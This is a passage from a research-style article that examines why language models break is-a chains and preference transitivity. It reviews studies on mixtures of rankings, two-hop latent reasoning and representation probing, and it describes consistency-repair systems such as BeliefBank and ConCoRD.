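A single is-a chain can provide substantial evidence against a mixture but never for one. Five-sixths of all possible combinations of three yes-rates meet the limit, so the Bayes factor in favour of a mixture cannot exceed 1.2. Reaching a Bayes factor of 3.16 would take at least seven chains that share no questions, all fitting almost perfectly.

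### Testing for several rankings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the mixture idea more directly. They asked seven open models to compare 50 jokes, 50 potential victims of a runaway car, 50 US cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The models judged every pair in four wordings and both orders.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices. Many standard models of choice give each item a score, add random noise to the scores of the two items being compared, and choose the item with the higher total. If the noise is independent and follows the same distribution for every item, the choice rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. They measured the average shortfall from that condition and compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 data sets simulated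 from a single ranking. In nearly all cases, the observed shortfall was too large for a single ranking to explain. It remained significant when they analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts did not cause it.

In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

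This result rules out a single ranking with uniform noise, but not a single ranking with a different error rate for each comparison. Suppose A ranks above B and B above C. A model could choose correctly 95% of the time between A and B and between B and C, but only 80% of the time between A and C. Those rates violate the strong condition even though the model has only one ranking and its majority choice is correct for every pair.

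Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each choice, the fitted model picks one ranking at random, then either follows its scores or, with some probability, tosses a coin. They summarised the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings share it equally. The table gives this number for the two factual tasks, which are closer to is-a judgments because they have correct answers.

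| Model | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 2.97 (the fit was unreliable) |

In the factual tasks, the extra rankings often reflected confusion about particular items. For example, Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B put it third, and the one with the most weight put it 41st. In a taxonomy, a model might similarly place whales usually under mammals but sometimes under fish. A single ranking did not always reflect knowledge, either. Chawla and colleagues suggest that some models had one uninformative ranking of half-lives because they had too little knowledge to produce several conflicting ones.

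To check that the mixture was not just fitting noise, they left out all comparisons of some pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes.

The evidence for separate rankings is still indirect. The fit uses only how often each item beat each other item and assumes that the model picks a ranking afresh for every choice, so it cannot show that the same ranking governs several choices in a row. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent check on the rankings they found.

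For Gemma 3 12B, the first test rejected a single noisy ranking on all four tasks, but the mixture fit found only one effective ranking on three of them. Something other than a mixture, such as unequal error rates, must account for at least part of the model's intransitivity.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a more favourable conclusion about coherence. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall of 10% in global poverty. For most experiments they asked each prompt ten times and averaged over both orders of the options. They then sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated the probability of a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This probability fell sharply as models became larger and more capable, to below 1% in the largest, compared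 with 25% for a model that chose at random.

This doesn't contradict the results of Chawla and colleagues, who used a much stricter condition. Rates of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 violate strong stochastic transitivity but produce a cycle only about 2% of the time. The outcomes also differed greatly in value. One was a devastating asteroid impact, which a model can easily rank below a kayak. Comparing similar outcomes would be a harder test.

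Mazeika and colleagues also examined cases in which a model kept choosing the same option, A or B, regardless of which outcome it stood for. They interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt allows no ties. Treating these answers as 50–50 choices made a single scale of values fit the models' other choices better. In an is-a test, a persistent yes or no might likewise be a default answer when the model is undecided.

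The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind the best current models. If is-a judgments follow the same trend as preferences among outcomes, current models should break fewer is-a chains than these did, but preferences are too different from category judgments to establish that.

### From rankings to taxonomies

The preference tests assume a complete ranking. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) explains that forcing a choice between two options imposes two further conditions: respondents must choose one option, and they cannot choose both. The rates for "A over B" and "B over A" therefore add up to 1.

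An is-a relation may hold in neither direction. "A dog is a cat" and "a cat is a dog" are both false, so both yes-rates should be close to 0. The fitted rankings of Chawla and colleagues cannot represent this, because they give each item a score and derive the choice rates from the difference between scores. At least one of the two statements would then have a rate of 1/2 or more. A mixture for is-a judgments has to consist of taxonomies in which categories can be unrelated. Five distinct categories have 4,231 possible taxonomies of this kind, compared with 120 possible rankings.

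The limits change as well. In preferences, $q_1 + q_2 - q_3$ must lie between 0 and 1, because the pattern no, no, yes is a cycle in the opposite direction. In a taxonomy, that pattern is coherent. For example, a dog is not a plant, a plant is not an animal, and a dog is an animal. The lower limit should therefore be dropped for taxonomies, because it would count correct answers as violations.

According to Song and colleagues, the chain limits are sufficient for complete rankings of up to five options, but is-a questions can need further limits with only three categories if the tester asks about both directions. Suppose a model has a yes-rate of 0.5 for "Is a sofa a couch?", "Is a couch a settee?" and "Is a settee a sofa?", and 0 for the three reverse questions. These rates meet every chain limit. But a coherent taxonomy with any two of the first three links would also need one of the reverse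 links. Those have a yes-rate of 0, so each taxonomy in the model can contain at most one of the first three links. Their yes-rates could then add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.5.

The order-constrained Bayes factor still works once the tester replaces the list of inequalities. Strong stochastic transitivity does not apply to category inclusion. It makes sense for options on a scale, where A should beat C more clearly than it beats B, but a model need not be more confident that a poodle is an animal than that a poodle is a dog.

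### Holding the context fixed

Yes-rates that meet the limit could come from a mixture of coherent taxonomies, but they do not have to. Suppose a tester uses two prompts equally often:

| | Answers under prompt 1 | Answers under prompt 2 | Overall yes-rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes, no, no | no, yes, no | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Model B | yes, yes, no | no, no, no | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The two models have identical overall rates, which score exactly 1. Model A is coherent under both prompts, but Model B contradicts itself every time it is given the first one. Only the combinations of answers within each prompt show this difference.

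Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, makes this argument against tests based on choice rates alone. In his invented example, a person answers the same three questions in 200 blocks. The rates meet the mixture limit, with a score of 0.99. But 71 of the blocks contain the broken-chain pattern, compared with about 57 if the three answers were independent. The independence model fits the counts of the eight possible answer patterns badly. The true-and-error model fits them almost perfectly, and under it the true pattern is intransitive in 66% of the blocks.

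A tester can create such blocks for a language model by asking all three questions in the same context, which could be a wording, a persona such as a zoologist or a cook, or the opening of a conversation. Separate calls share only prompt text, so anything that selects a taxonomy for all three questions has to be in that text.

For a persona or a wording, the tester writes perhaps 50 contexts and asks each of the three questions ten times in each context, in separate calls, which takes 1,500 calls per chain. The contexts should not define the categories or hint at the answers. The tester then computes the three yes-rates and the score for each context as well as overall.

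The tester can branch a conversation so that several answers share a context but cannot influence one another. The model first writes a short passage on a related subject, such as how people classify living things. The tester then copies that passage into three separate calls and asks one question in each. Repeating this with many passages shows whether the taxonomy changes from one passage to the next. The same approach works for reasoning models if the tester can copy their written reasoning, but this is not possible with many commercial models.

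To see whether the context matters, the tester compares the real blocks with shuffled ones, which take each of the three answers from a different, randomly chosen context. Shuffling leaves the overall yes-rates unchanged but removes any link between answers in the same context.

| Explanation | Broken chains within a context | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| The context selects a coherent taxonomy | few or none | more |
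| The model is incoherent in every context | many | about as many |
| The model is incoherent only in some contexts | many in those contexts | usually fewer |
| The model has one coherent taxonomy with independent errors | some, at a similar rate throughout | about as many |

In the example of humans, mammals and animals, suppose the model uses the zoological sense in 60 of 100 contexts and the everyday sense in the other 40. The real blocks would contain no broken chains, while the shuffled ones would contain about 24. That would be good evidence for a mixture, since one taxonomy with independent errors would produce about as many broken chains in the real blocks as in the shuffled ones.

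If shuffling makes no difference, the chosen contexts may not be the ones that switch the model between taxonomies. The model might also vary its answers at random within each context. In that case, a mixture predicts the same results as independent errors in separate calls, and only yes-rates that break the limit would be evidence against a mixture. The clearest evidence against a mixture is a chain that consistently scores well above 1 across contexts, with answers too stable for errors on one question to explain the excess.

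## Why a model can hold two links and lack the third

A model's stable incoherence may come from its training. A language model learns by predicting text, and nothing in that process checks that a model which accepts that poodles are dogs and that dogs are animals also accepts that poodles are animals. The model may be answering from word association, which need not be transitive. It may also have learned both links correctly but be unable to combine them when it answers immediately.

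### Association without direction

BERT learned by filling in hidden words, and it readily completes "A robin is a …" with "bird". Guerin and Chemla (2023), in *It is a Bird Therefore it is a Robin*, point out that it could do this just because the two words often appear together. A model with only that association would have no reason to prefer "A robin is a bird" to "A bird is a robin". They therefore compared the probability of "bird" in the two positions:

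$$\sigma = \log \frac{P(\text{bird} \mid \text{A robin is a } \square)}{P(\text{bird} \mid \text{A } \square \text{ is a robin})}$$

A positive score means the model assigns a higher probability to the correct direction than to the reverse. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02, for example, give a score of 2.3 in natural logarithms.

For each pair of nouns, Guerin and Chemla chose the articles and linking phrase ("is", "is a kind of" and so on) that suited the pair best. They made this choice with both nouns hidden, so it could not depend on whether the model linked them. The table shows the results for the standard version of BERT on pairs from four sources.

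| Source | Pairs | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 110,663 | 0.38 | 3.85 |
| T-REx | 2,489 | 1.14 | 3.45 |
| ConceptNet | 49,572 | 0.85 | 2.76 |
| BLESS | 1,200 | 0.68 | 3.42 |

The means are positive but much smaller than the spread. If the logarithms are natural, the WordNet mean corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 47. On average, 45% of the pairs scored in the wrong direction.

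A word like "bird" might be more common at the end of such sentences than at the start. Guerin and Chemla's second score corrects for this by subtracting the model's preference when the other noun is hidden. The mean of this score was also positive for all five models they tested and all four sources. Unfamiliar words explain part of the weakness. In four of the five models, the mean of the first score was highest for BLESS, a set filtered by crowd workers that has fewer obscure words.

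The models also had trouble with words that express inference. "It's a robin, therefore it's a bird" makes sense, and "because" should fit better with the nouns reversed, as in "It's a bird because it's a robin". In most tests of standard BERT, however, "because" had the same preferred order as "therefore". Guerin and Chemla note that people may not use the two words as exact opposites either.

The test used old models and measured the probability of a hidden word, not how often a model answers yes. But it shows how association could lead to inconsistent judgments. People write about poodles and dogs, and about dogs and animals, but have less reason to mention poodles and animals together. A model that relied on such pairings could accept that poodles are dogs and that dogs are animals, but deny that poodles are animals.

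### Links that the model cannot combine

A model can also learn the direction of every link in a chain and still fail to combine them. When it answers immediately, it produces the first word of its answer in one pass through its layers. If it has stored the link from poodle to animal, it only has to retrieve that link. Otherwise it has to get from poodle to dog and from dog to animal in the same pass, which researchers call two-hop reasoning.

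Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts so that the models could not have stored the combined answer. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

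The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly if they first wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

One possible cause is the order in which the model looks up the two facts. If it looks up Russ's spouse in a late layer and Hay's birthplace in an early one, it finds the spouse too late to use the birthplace. But about half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, so this would not explain a complete failure. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first fact of each pair into Llama's lower layers and the second into higher ones, and the model still failed. Training it to represent the spouse in a middle layer did not help either.

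The models did combine facts in some other conditions. Llama had some success when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when one fact was invented and the other was real, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and the creator of that language. In this last case, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, roughly a third of what it would have scored by combining the facts whenever it could recall both.

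Balesni and colleagues suggest that models have trouble combining two links because of how they learn the middle term. From "Russ is married to Hay", a model learns to produce "Hay" as an output, and from "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to start from "Hay" as an input. The internal form that suits the output may not work as an input for the next lookup.

Later work on a small model supports a version of this idea. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model from scratch on symbols. It learned every individual fact, but its training included two-hop questions about only some of them. It could later combine new pairs of facts if the second fact had been the second step of a two-hop question in training, but it always failed if that fact had appeared only on its own.

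To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's internal vector for the middle term with a vector for the same term taken from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, so the lower layers had formed a reusable representation of the middle term and the upper layers were using it. For single facts, however, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output, so the upper layers never had to look up those facts from an internal vector. When the researchers trained them to do so, the model answered many of the two-hop questions it had failed before.

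If large models work the same way, a chain should hold more often when its middle category is a common intermediate step in inferences. Models have probably had much practice drawing conclusions from "a dog is an animal" and far less from "a drupe is a fruit".

### How often large models combine facts

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. They built questions that combine facts from Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", and kept only those for which the model knew each fact separately. The table shows the results for three of the larger models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

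| Facts to combine | Facts in the prompt | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% correct | 37–64% correct |
| 3 | at least 94% | – |
| 4 or more | falling, to 29% or less at six | 12% or less |

The facts in the prompt used invented names and came with 16 decoy chains, so the models could not answer from memory or guess from the relation alone.

Smaller models can fail even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years and three statements that two people were born in the same year. Each question takes two steps, and guessing would be right a third of the time. After training on a trillion tokens (words and word pieces), models with 8 billion parameters were right at most about 50% of the time, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The difference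 from Detkov and colleagues' result probably comes from the size and training of the models, so a model has to learn to answer correctly even from facts in the prompt.

Newer models are better at combining facts from memory, though the trend is uneven. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

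A model can appear to combine facts when it has memorised the result. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Is-a chains rarely pass this filter, because many texts mention both dogs and animals, or even state that poodles are animals.

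For the same reason, failures on two-hop questions do not translate directly into broken chains. Suppose a model has stored the third link for a share $m$ of the chains whose first two links it accepts. For the rest, it combines the two links with probability $c$ and otherwise answers no. The share of broken chains is then

$$\tau = (1 - m)(1 - c)$$

If $c$ is 0.5 and the model has stored 95% of the third links, only 2.5% of the chains break. If it has stored only 20% of them, as might happen with obscure species or industrial parts, 40% break. The same weakness could therefore cause very few errors in questions about poodles but many in questions about drupes. Real rates would be lower if the model tends to say yes when it is unsure.

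### A taxonomy of invented words

The two-hop studies are mostly about people, places and dates. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead used a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties. They replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They wrote 2,200 short documents about this hierarchy and either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or put documents in its prompt.

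The model had to pick the correct statement from several options. The wrong options were true of something else in the hierarchy, so a familiar-sounding phrase was not enough. There were four kinds of test:

- rephrased statements from the documents
- reversals, such as inferring that abmes include gruds from the statement that gruds are a type of abmes
- syllogisms, such as inferring that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony
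- held-out categories, for which the documents gave only the parent category and the model had to infer the rest

The model did better with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, most clearly on reversals and syllogisms. Fine-tuning therefore left the model with links that it could restate but not always use.

Putting the documents in the prompt barely helped with held-out categories. This test is the closest to an is-a chain, because the model can reach the answer only through the single link to the parent category. In the other tests, additional facts about a category could suggest the right answer by association. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar point about a smaller experiment with syllogisms. A model that has seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might produce "All X include Z" just because it has learned to associate those words.

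The weak result may also have a more mundane cause. With its largest datasets, the team put only one in eight documents into the prompt, so the prompt may sometimes have lacked the one fact that mattered. The study also tested only one model, now long superseded, and nonsense words may make any reasoning harder.

### What writing out the middle step adds

A model that reasons in writing doesn't have to connect the two links in a single pass. When asked whether a poodle is an animal, it can first write that a poodle is a dog. The word "dog" is then part of the text it reads for the next step, so it can retrieve "a dog is an animal" in the form it learned. Both links are now in the context, and Detkov and colleagues' three models combined two facts every time when both were in the context.

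This process can still fail because the model has to find a useful middle category and recall both links correctly. If it recalls each link 95% of the time, independently, it will recall both about 90% of the time. It might also use a different middle category, reasoning that a poodle is a pet and that some pets are robots.

Writing out the reasoning also fixes only the current answer, because it does not change the model's stored links. The same model could answer yes after reasoning and no when it has to answer immediately, so a tester who reports a break rate has to state which condition it was measured under.

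Detkov and colleagues deliberately switched reasoning off, and the Gemini and Claude figures also come from immediate answers. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often a reasoning model breaks chains in ordinary use, where it can write out the middle step. None of these studies tests the same is-a chains with and without reasoning.

A sound written argument does not prove how the model reached its answer either. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work showing that written reasoning does not always reflect what caused the answer. A model that has stored "a poodle is an animal" might write a two-step argument for it without needing the argument to reach that answer.

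### What the representations contain

If a model encoded the whole hierarchy in its internal vectors and used it, the model should rarely accept two links of a chain without accepting the third. Several recent studies have looked for such a hierarchy in the vectors, but finding one would not show that the model uses it.

Cao and colleagues, whose probe found indirect links only weakly, also tested whether it captured the direction of a link. They trained the probe on each pair of words in one order, then swapped the words and checked whether it predicted the opposite relation. A pair counted as correct only if the probe got both orders right. After the same correction for random vectors as before, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.18 out of 1 for links to a broader category, and the three other sources of vectors scored between 0.04 and 0.12.

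They also removed either the word itself or its proper context from the vectors. Llama's score for indirect links fell by an average of 0.24 without the word and rose by 0.07 without the proper context. What little the probe found therefore came from the words themselves, not from how the sentence used them. That would fit a model that relies on general associations between words, but the study shows only what one simple kind of probe can extract, not what Llama uses.

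*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* reports stronger signals, with a less demanding test. Its probe had to tell whether two words were synonyms, opposites, unrelated, or linked by hypernymy (the relation to a broader term) or hyponymy (the relation to a narrower one). At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe identified 84% of the hyponymy pairs and 75% of the hypernymy pairs. Reversing the words changed the picture:

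| Llama 3.1 8B | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 88% | 81% |
| Hyponymy | 89% | 65% |

The study concludes that models favour hypernymy, but their hypernymy judgments have an advantage only in holding up under the reversal test, not in plain accuracy. It is also unclear which word order has this advantage, because one example in the study treats dog–animal as hypernymy, while the description of the reversal test gives that label to "The word animal relates to dog".

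The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector down into many features, to remove from the vectors the 256 features most important for each relation. This changed the probe's correct verdict on 35% of the hypernymy pairs and 41% of the hyponymy pairs. The probe's margin of confidence fell about five times as far for hyponymy, which suggests that information about hypernymy is spread over more features. The experiment shows that the information is present and that the researchers can manipulate it. But they measured the probe's verdicts, not Llama's answers, and do not claim that Llama uses the information.

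In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for components, groups of features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B that become active together. When they removed the component for China and strengthened the one for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". Such swaps worked 96% of the time across questions about ten countries, so the model uses these components.

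An appendix applies the method to the class, order and family of 26 animals. For a given animal, the component from the question about its class was generally part of the component from the question about its order, which was in turn part of the one for its family. Grouping the animals by how much their family components overlapped recovered their classes quite accurately, but made notable mistakes among orders and families.

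Removing the animal components changed the model's output, so they contain information that it uses. This doesn't show that it uses the nesting, because a question about a narrower category may need more features, and the experiment did not test whether Gemma infers an animal's class from its family. The model also got some of the questions wrong, and replacing one animal's component with another's worked poorly, so Deng and colleagues left the animals out of their main results.

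Of these studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues traces the middle term from one fact to the next and shows that the model depends on it. That study used a small model trained on symbols. The same experiment on an is-a chain would replace the vector for "dog" while a large model answers "Is a poodle an animal?" to see whether the answer changes.

### Predictions that separate the causes

A third possible cause is that the model has learned the wrong answer directly, for example from texts that contrast humans with animals. It could then answer that a human is not an animal even though it can combine the other two links.

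The table shows what each cause predicts for a broken poodle chain.

| Change to the test | Word association | Links not combined | Wrong answer learned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Is every dog a poodle?" | often yes | no | no |
| Choose X and Z further apart, but equally often mentioned together | no effect | more breaks | no regular effect |
| State both links in the prompt | more yeses, including to reversed questions | chain repaired | break may remain |
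| Allow written reasoning | more yeses, including to reversed questions | chain usually repaired | break may remain |

Flan-T5-XL may be a case of the last kind, since Uceda-Sosa and colleagues could not repair it by adding facts to the prompt. But it is a small, old model, and it might instead have failed to combine those facts.

Testing whether breaks follow word co-occurrence is not enough on its own. Association predicts more breaks when X and Z seldom appear together in text, but so does a failure to combine links, because the model is then less likely to have stored the third link. The tester has to vary co-occurrence and the number of steps separately. With the first two questions of every chain answered yes, the break rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

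| | X and Z often appear together | X and Z seldom appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Two links apart | 2% | 15% |
| Four links apart | 2% | 40% |

If association alone explained the results, the two rows would be about the same. Here the extra links matter only when the model is unlikely to have stored the answer, which suggests that it fails to combine the links. The tester should check that the model accepts every intermediate link, and can estimate co-occurrence from a large public collection of text. Very broad words such as "organism" need particular care because they are many steps from "poodle" and also rarely mentioned with it.

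Testers can rule out memorized answers by using invented categories. They can fine-tune an open model on two new is-a links, each in a separate document, and then ask about the third link, which follows from those two. If the model answers no, but answers yes when both links are in the prompt, word frequency in the original training text can't be the reason.

Another test varies what the model writes before answering. The tester asks each question three times, having the model answer immediately, after reasoning freely, and after copying out an unrelated passage of similar length. If the model only needs more computation, copying the passage should help too. If it needs to write out the middle category, it should get the third link right only when its reasoning mentions that a poodle is a dog.

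## Belief banks and constraint solvers

A separate program can catch a broken chain, whatever its cause, by storing the model's answers and comparing them. This external store is called a belief bank, after BeliefBank, the system that Kassner and colleagues built in 2021. BeliefBank has a record of the model's answers, a list of rules, and a solver that selects which answers to change, and it leaves the model unchanged.

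### How BeliefBank works

BeliefBank stores each answer as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence. For example, it might store "a poodle is a dog" as true with a weight of 0.9. It also uses rules, each with a weight that is the penalty for breaking it. Some rules are implications, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". Others make two categories mutually exclusive, so that nothing is both a bird and a fish.

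One answer can be subject to many rules, so repairing one violation may cause another. BeliefBank therefore gives all the answers and rules to a solver for weighted MaxSAT, short for maximum satisfiability. An ordinary satisfiability problem is to label every sentence true or false so that all the conditions hold. In the weighted version, the solver may break conditions at a price, and it looks for the labels with the lowest total price. BeliefBank treats the model's own answers as conditions too, so changing one of them also costs something:

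$$\text{total penalty} = \lambda \sum_{\text{changed answers}} w_i \;+ \sum_{\text{broken rules}} c_j$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of an answer and $c_j$ is the weight of a rule. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the model's confidence counts relative to the rules. Kassner and colleagues tuned it on questions they did not use in the main test.

BeliefBank's other mechanism is feedback, which puts stored answers into later prompts. The model wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish.

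Kassner and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which stored answers to feed back to the model. One picked three answers about the same animal or plant at random. The other used the rules to find the three that would clash most with a yes or a no to the new question. For "Is a poodle an animal?", those would include "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", because both clash with a no.

### One chain in the solver

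Suppose the model answers that X is a dog, with a weight of 0.9, and that X is not an animal, with a weight of 0.6. The rule "if X is a dog, then X is an animal" has a weight of 1.0, and $\lambda$ is 1. The table shows the penalty for each possible outcome, both with these weights and with the second answer's weight raised to 0.95.

| What the solver does | Penalty with "not an animal" at 0.6 | Penalty with "not an animal" at 0.95 |
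|---|---|---|
| leaves both answers and breaks the rule | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| changes the answer about animals | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| changes the answer about dogs | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| changes both answers | 1.5 | 1.85 |

In the first case, the repair with the lowest penalty is to accept that X is an animal, and in the second it is to deny that X is a dog. If X is a poodle, the second repair makes the two answers consistent, but both are then wrong.

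The solver can also leave the contradiction in place. If $\lambda$ were 2, the two single changes in the first case would carry penalties of 1.2 and 1.8, and breaking the rule would carry a smaller penalty of 1.0.

Other answers can prevent a bad repair. Suppose the model also answers, with a weight of 0.7, that X is a mammal, and there is a rule, with a weight of 1.0, that mammals are animals. Denying that X is an animal now means giving up both "dog" and "mammal", which have a total weight of 1.6, so the solver changes the answer about animals even if that answer has a weight of 0.95. In a similar case from the experiment, the model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Denying that it is a plant would have conflicted with "a pine is a tree" and other answers, so the solver changed the answer about vertebrates.

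BeliefBank takes its rules from outside the model, so it does not check whether the model accepts the middle link, "a dog is an animal". To test a whole chain, a program would need to store all three of the model's answers and add the transitivity rule, which has two conditions. The solver could then change any of the three answers.

### The experiment

Kassner and colleagues used 2,612 rules and 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. Implications made up 1,836 of the rules, and the rest came from 388 pairs of categories that exclude each other. The researchers used Macaw, a question-answering system built on Google's T5, without training it further.

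The researchers asked the questions in ten batches and scored the whole store after each one. The table gives the final results, with accuracy measured by F1.

| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw's raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random feedback on the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Relevant feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

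Accuracy and consistency did not always improve together. Random feedback raised F1 by more than eight points but did not change consistency. In the first batch, the solver raised consistency from 73.2 to 98.2 but F1 only from 69.2 to 72.3. The solver's F1 rose as the store grew, presumably because it could check each answer against more of the others.

Feedback also worked better when the store had already improved. When the researchers collected all the raw answers first and then asked every question again with relevant raw answers in the prompt, F1 reached 74.5, compared with 79.5 when the store grew batch by batch. In a small trial, a person corrected the errors in the store after the first batch, about six on average. This raised the solver's final F1 and consistency by two points each, beyond the effect of the corrections themselves.

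The researchers could only speculate about why a model does better when shown its own answers. The answers may direct it to the relevant facts, or they may settle the sense of an ambiguous word. For instance, "A swallow has wings" shows that "swallow" means the bird.

### Too many yeses

Macaw's errors were mostly yes answers to false statements. It answered yes to about 98% of the true statements (its recall), but only about 54% of its yes answers were right (its precision). It answered yes to the claims that a poodle is a plant and that a poodle is a bathroom.

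A model like this will rarely break a chain by denying that a poodle is an animal. Most of its violations probably involved a false yes, such as classing a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. BeliefBank's results are therefore better evidence about rules that exclude categories than about transitivity. Later models can have the same fault. A survey, *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), cites Llama 2 70B, which answered yes when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one.

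The solver also introduced mistakes, such as changing Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat to "a rat is a cat". Macaw had answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and under the weaker reverse rules mentioned earlier, each such answer counted slightly in favour of "cat". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 0.8 for changing Macaw's answer and 1.0 for breaking the rule that a rat is not a feline. Breaking seven weak rules with a weight of 0.3 each would add 2.1, more than the other two penalties combined, so the solver would choose "cat". The outcome therefore depends on how many rules someone happened to write about cats.

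Feedback can also spread errors, as in the earlier poodle and mammal example. The order of the questions affects which errors spread, because an early mistake can enter many later prompts.

### Where the improvement came from

The rules came from outside Macaw. The researchers took the implications from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts, and filtered them by hand. They took the exclusions from the taxonomies in ConceptNet and WordNet, assuming that categories under the same parent do not overlap. The solver therefore used a checked taxonomy that the model lacked, and some of the gain in accuracy came from that taxonomy.

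The solver was built to minimise violations of a given set of rules, and its consistency score counts violations of those same rules. A score of 96% therefore shows that the solver worked as intended, but not how consistent the answers would be on rules outside that set.

The F1 score is not fully independent of the rules either. The researchers labelled only the most specific statements by hand and used the rules to derive the other labels, so an answer that follows the rules is more likely to match the answer key, even where a rule is wrong. But F1 could still have fallen if the solver had usually changed correct answers to incorrect ones, and it rose by 16.5 points.

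### ConCoRD: rules from a second model

Handwritten rules limit a belief bank to the subjects they cover. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) replaced them with a second model in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Their system, ConCoRD, turns each answer into a statement and gives pairs of statements to the second model, which is trained to recognise whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. These judgments become the rules, weighted by the second model's confidence. A MaxSAT solver then chooses the final answers, with a tuned setting for how much each model influences the result.

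Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank data with two sizes of Macaw. They compared it with the same solver using the BeliefBank rules. Consistency here always means consistency with the BeliefBank rules.

| Model | Measure | Raw answers | BeliefBank's rules | ConCoRD's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | F1 | 83.1 | 86.2 | 91.4 |
| Macaw-Large | consistency | 83.5 | 93.4 | 92.0 |
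| Macaw-3B | F1 | 85.5 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| Macaw-3B | consistency | 87.1 | 93.6 | 94.7 |

The raw scores are much higher than in the BeliefBank study, although Macaw-Large is the same size as the model used there. Mitchell and colleagues count the facts and rules differently, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

ConCoRD's scores avoid part of the circularity, because its solver did not use the rules by which its consistency was measured. ConCoRD also reached a higher F1 than the solver with the hand-checked rules. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better here than strictly following a fixed list. The second model may also have found useful relations that the list lacked.

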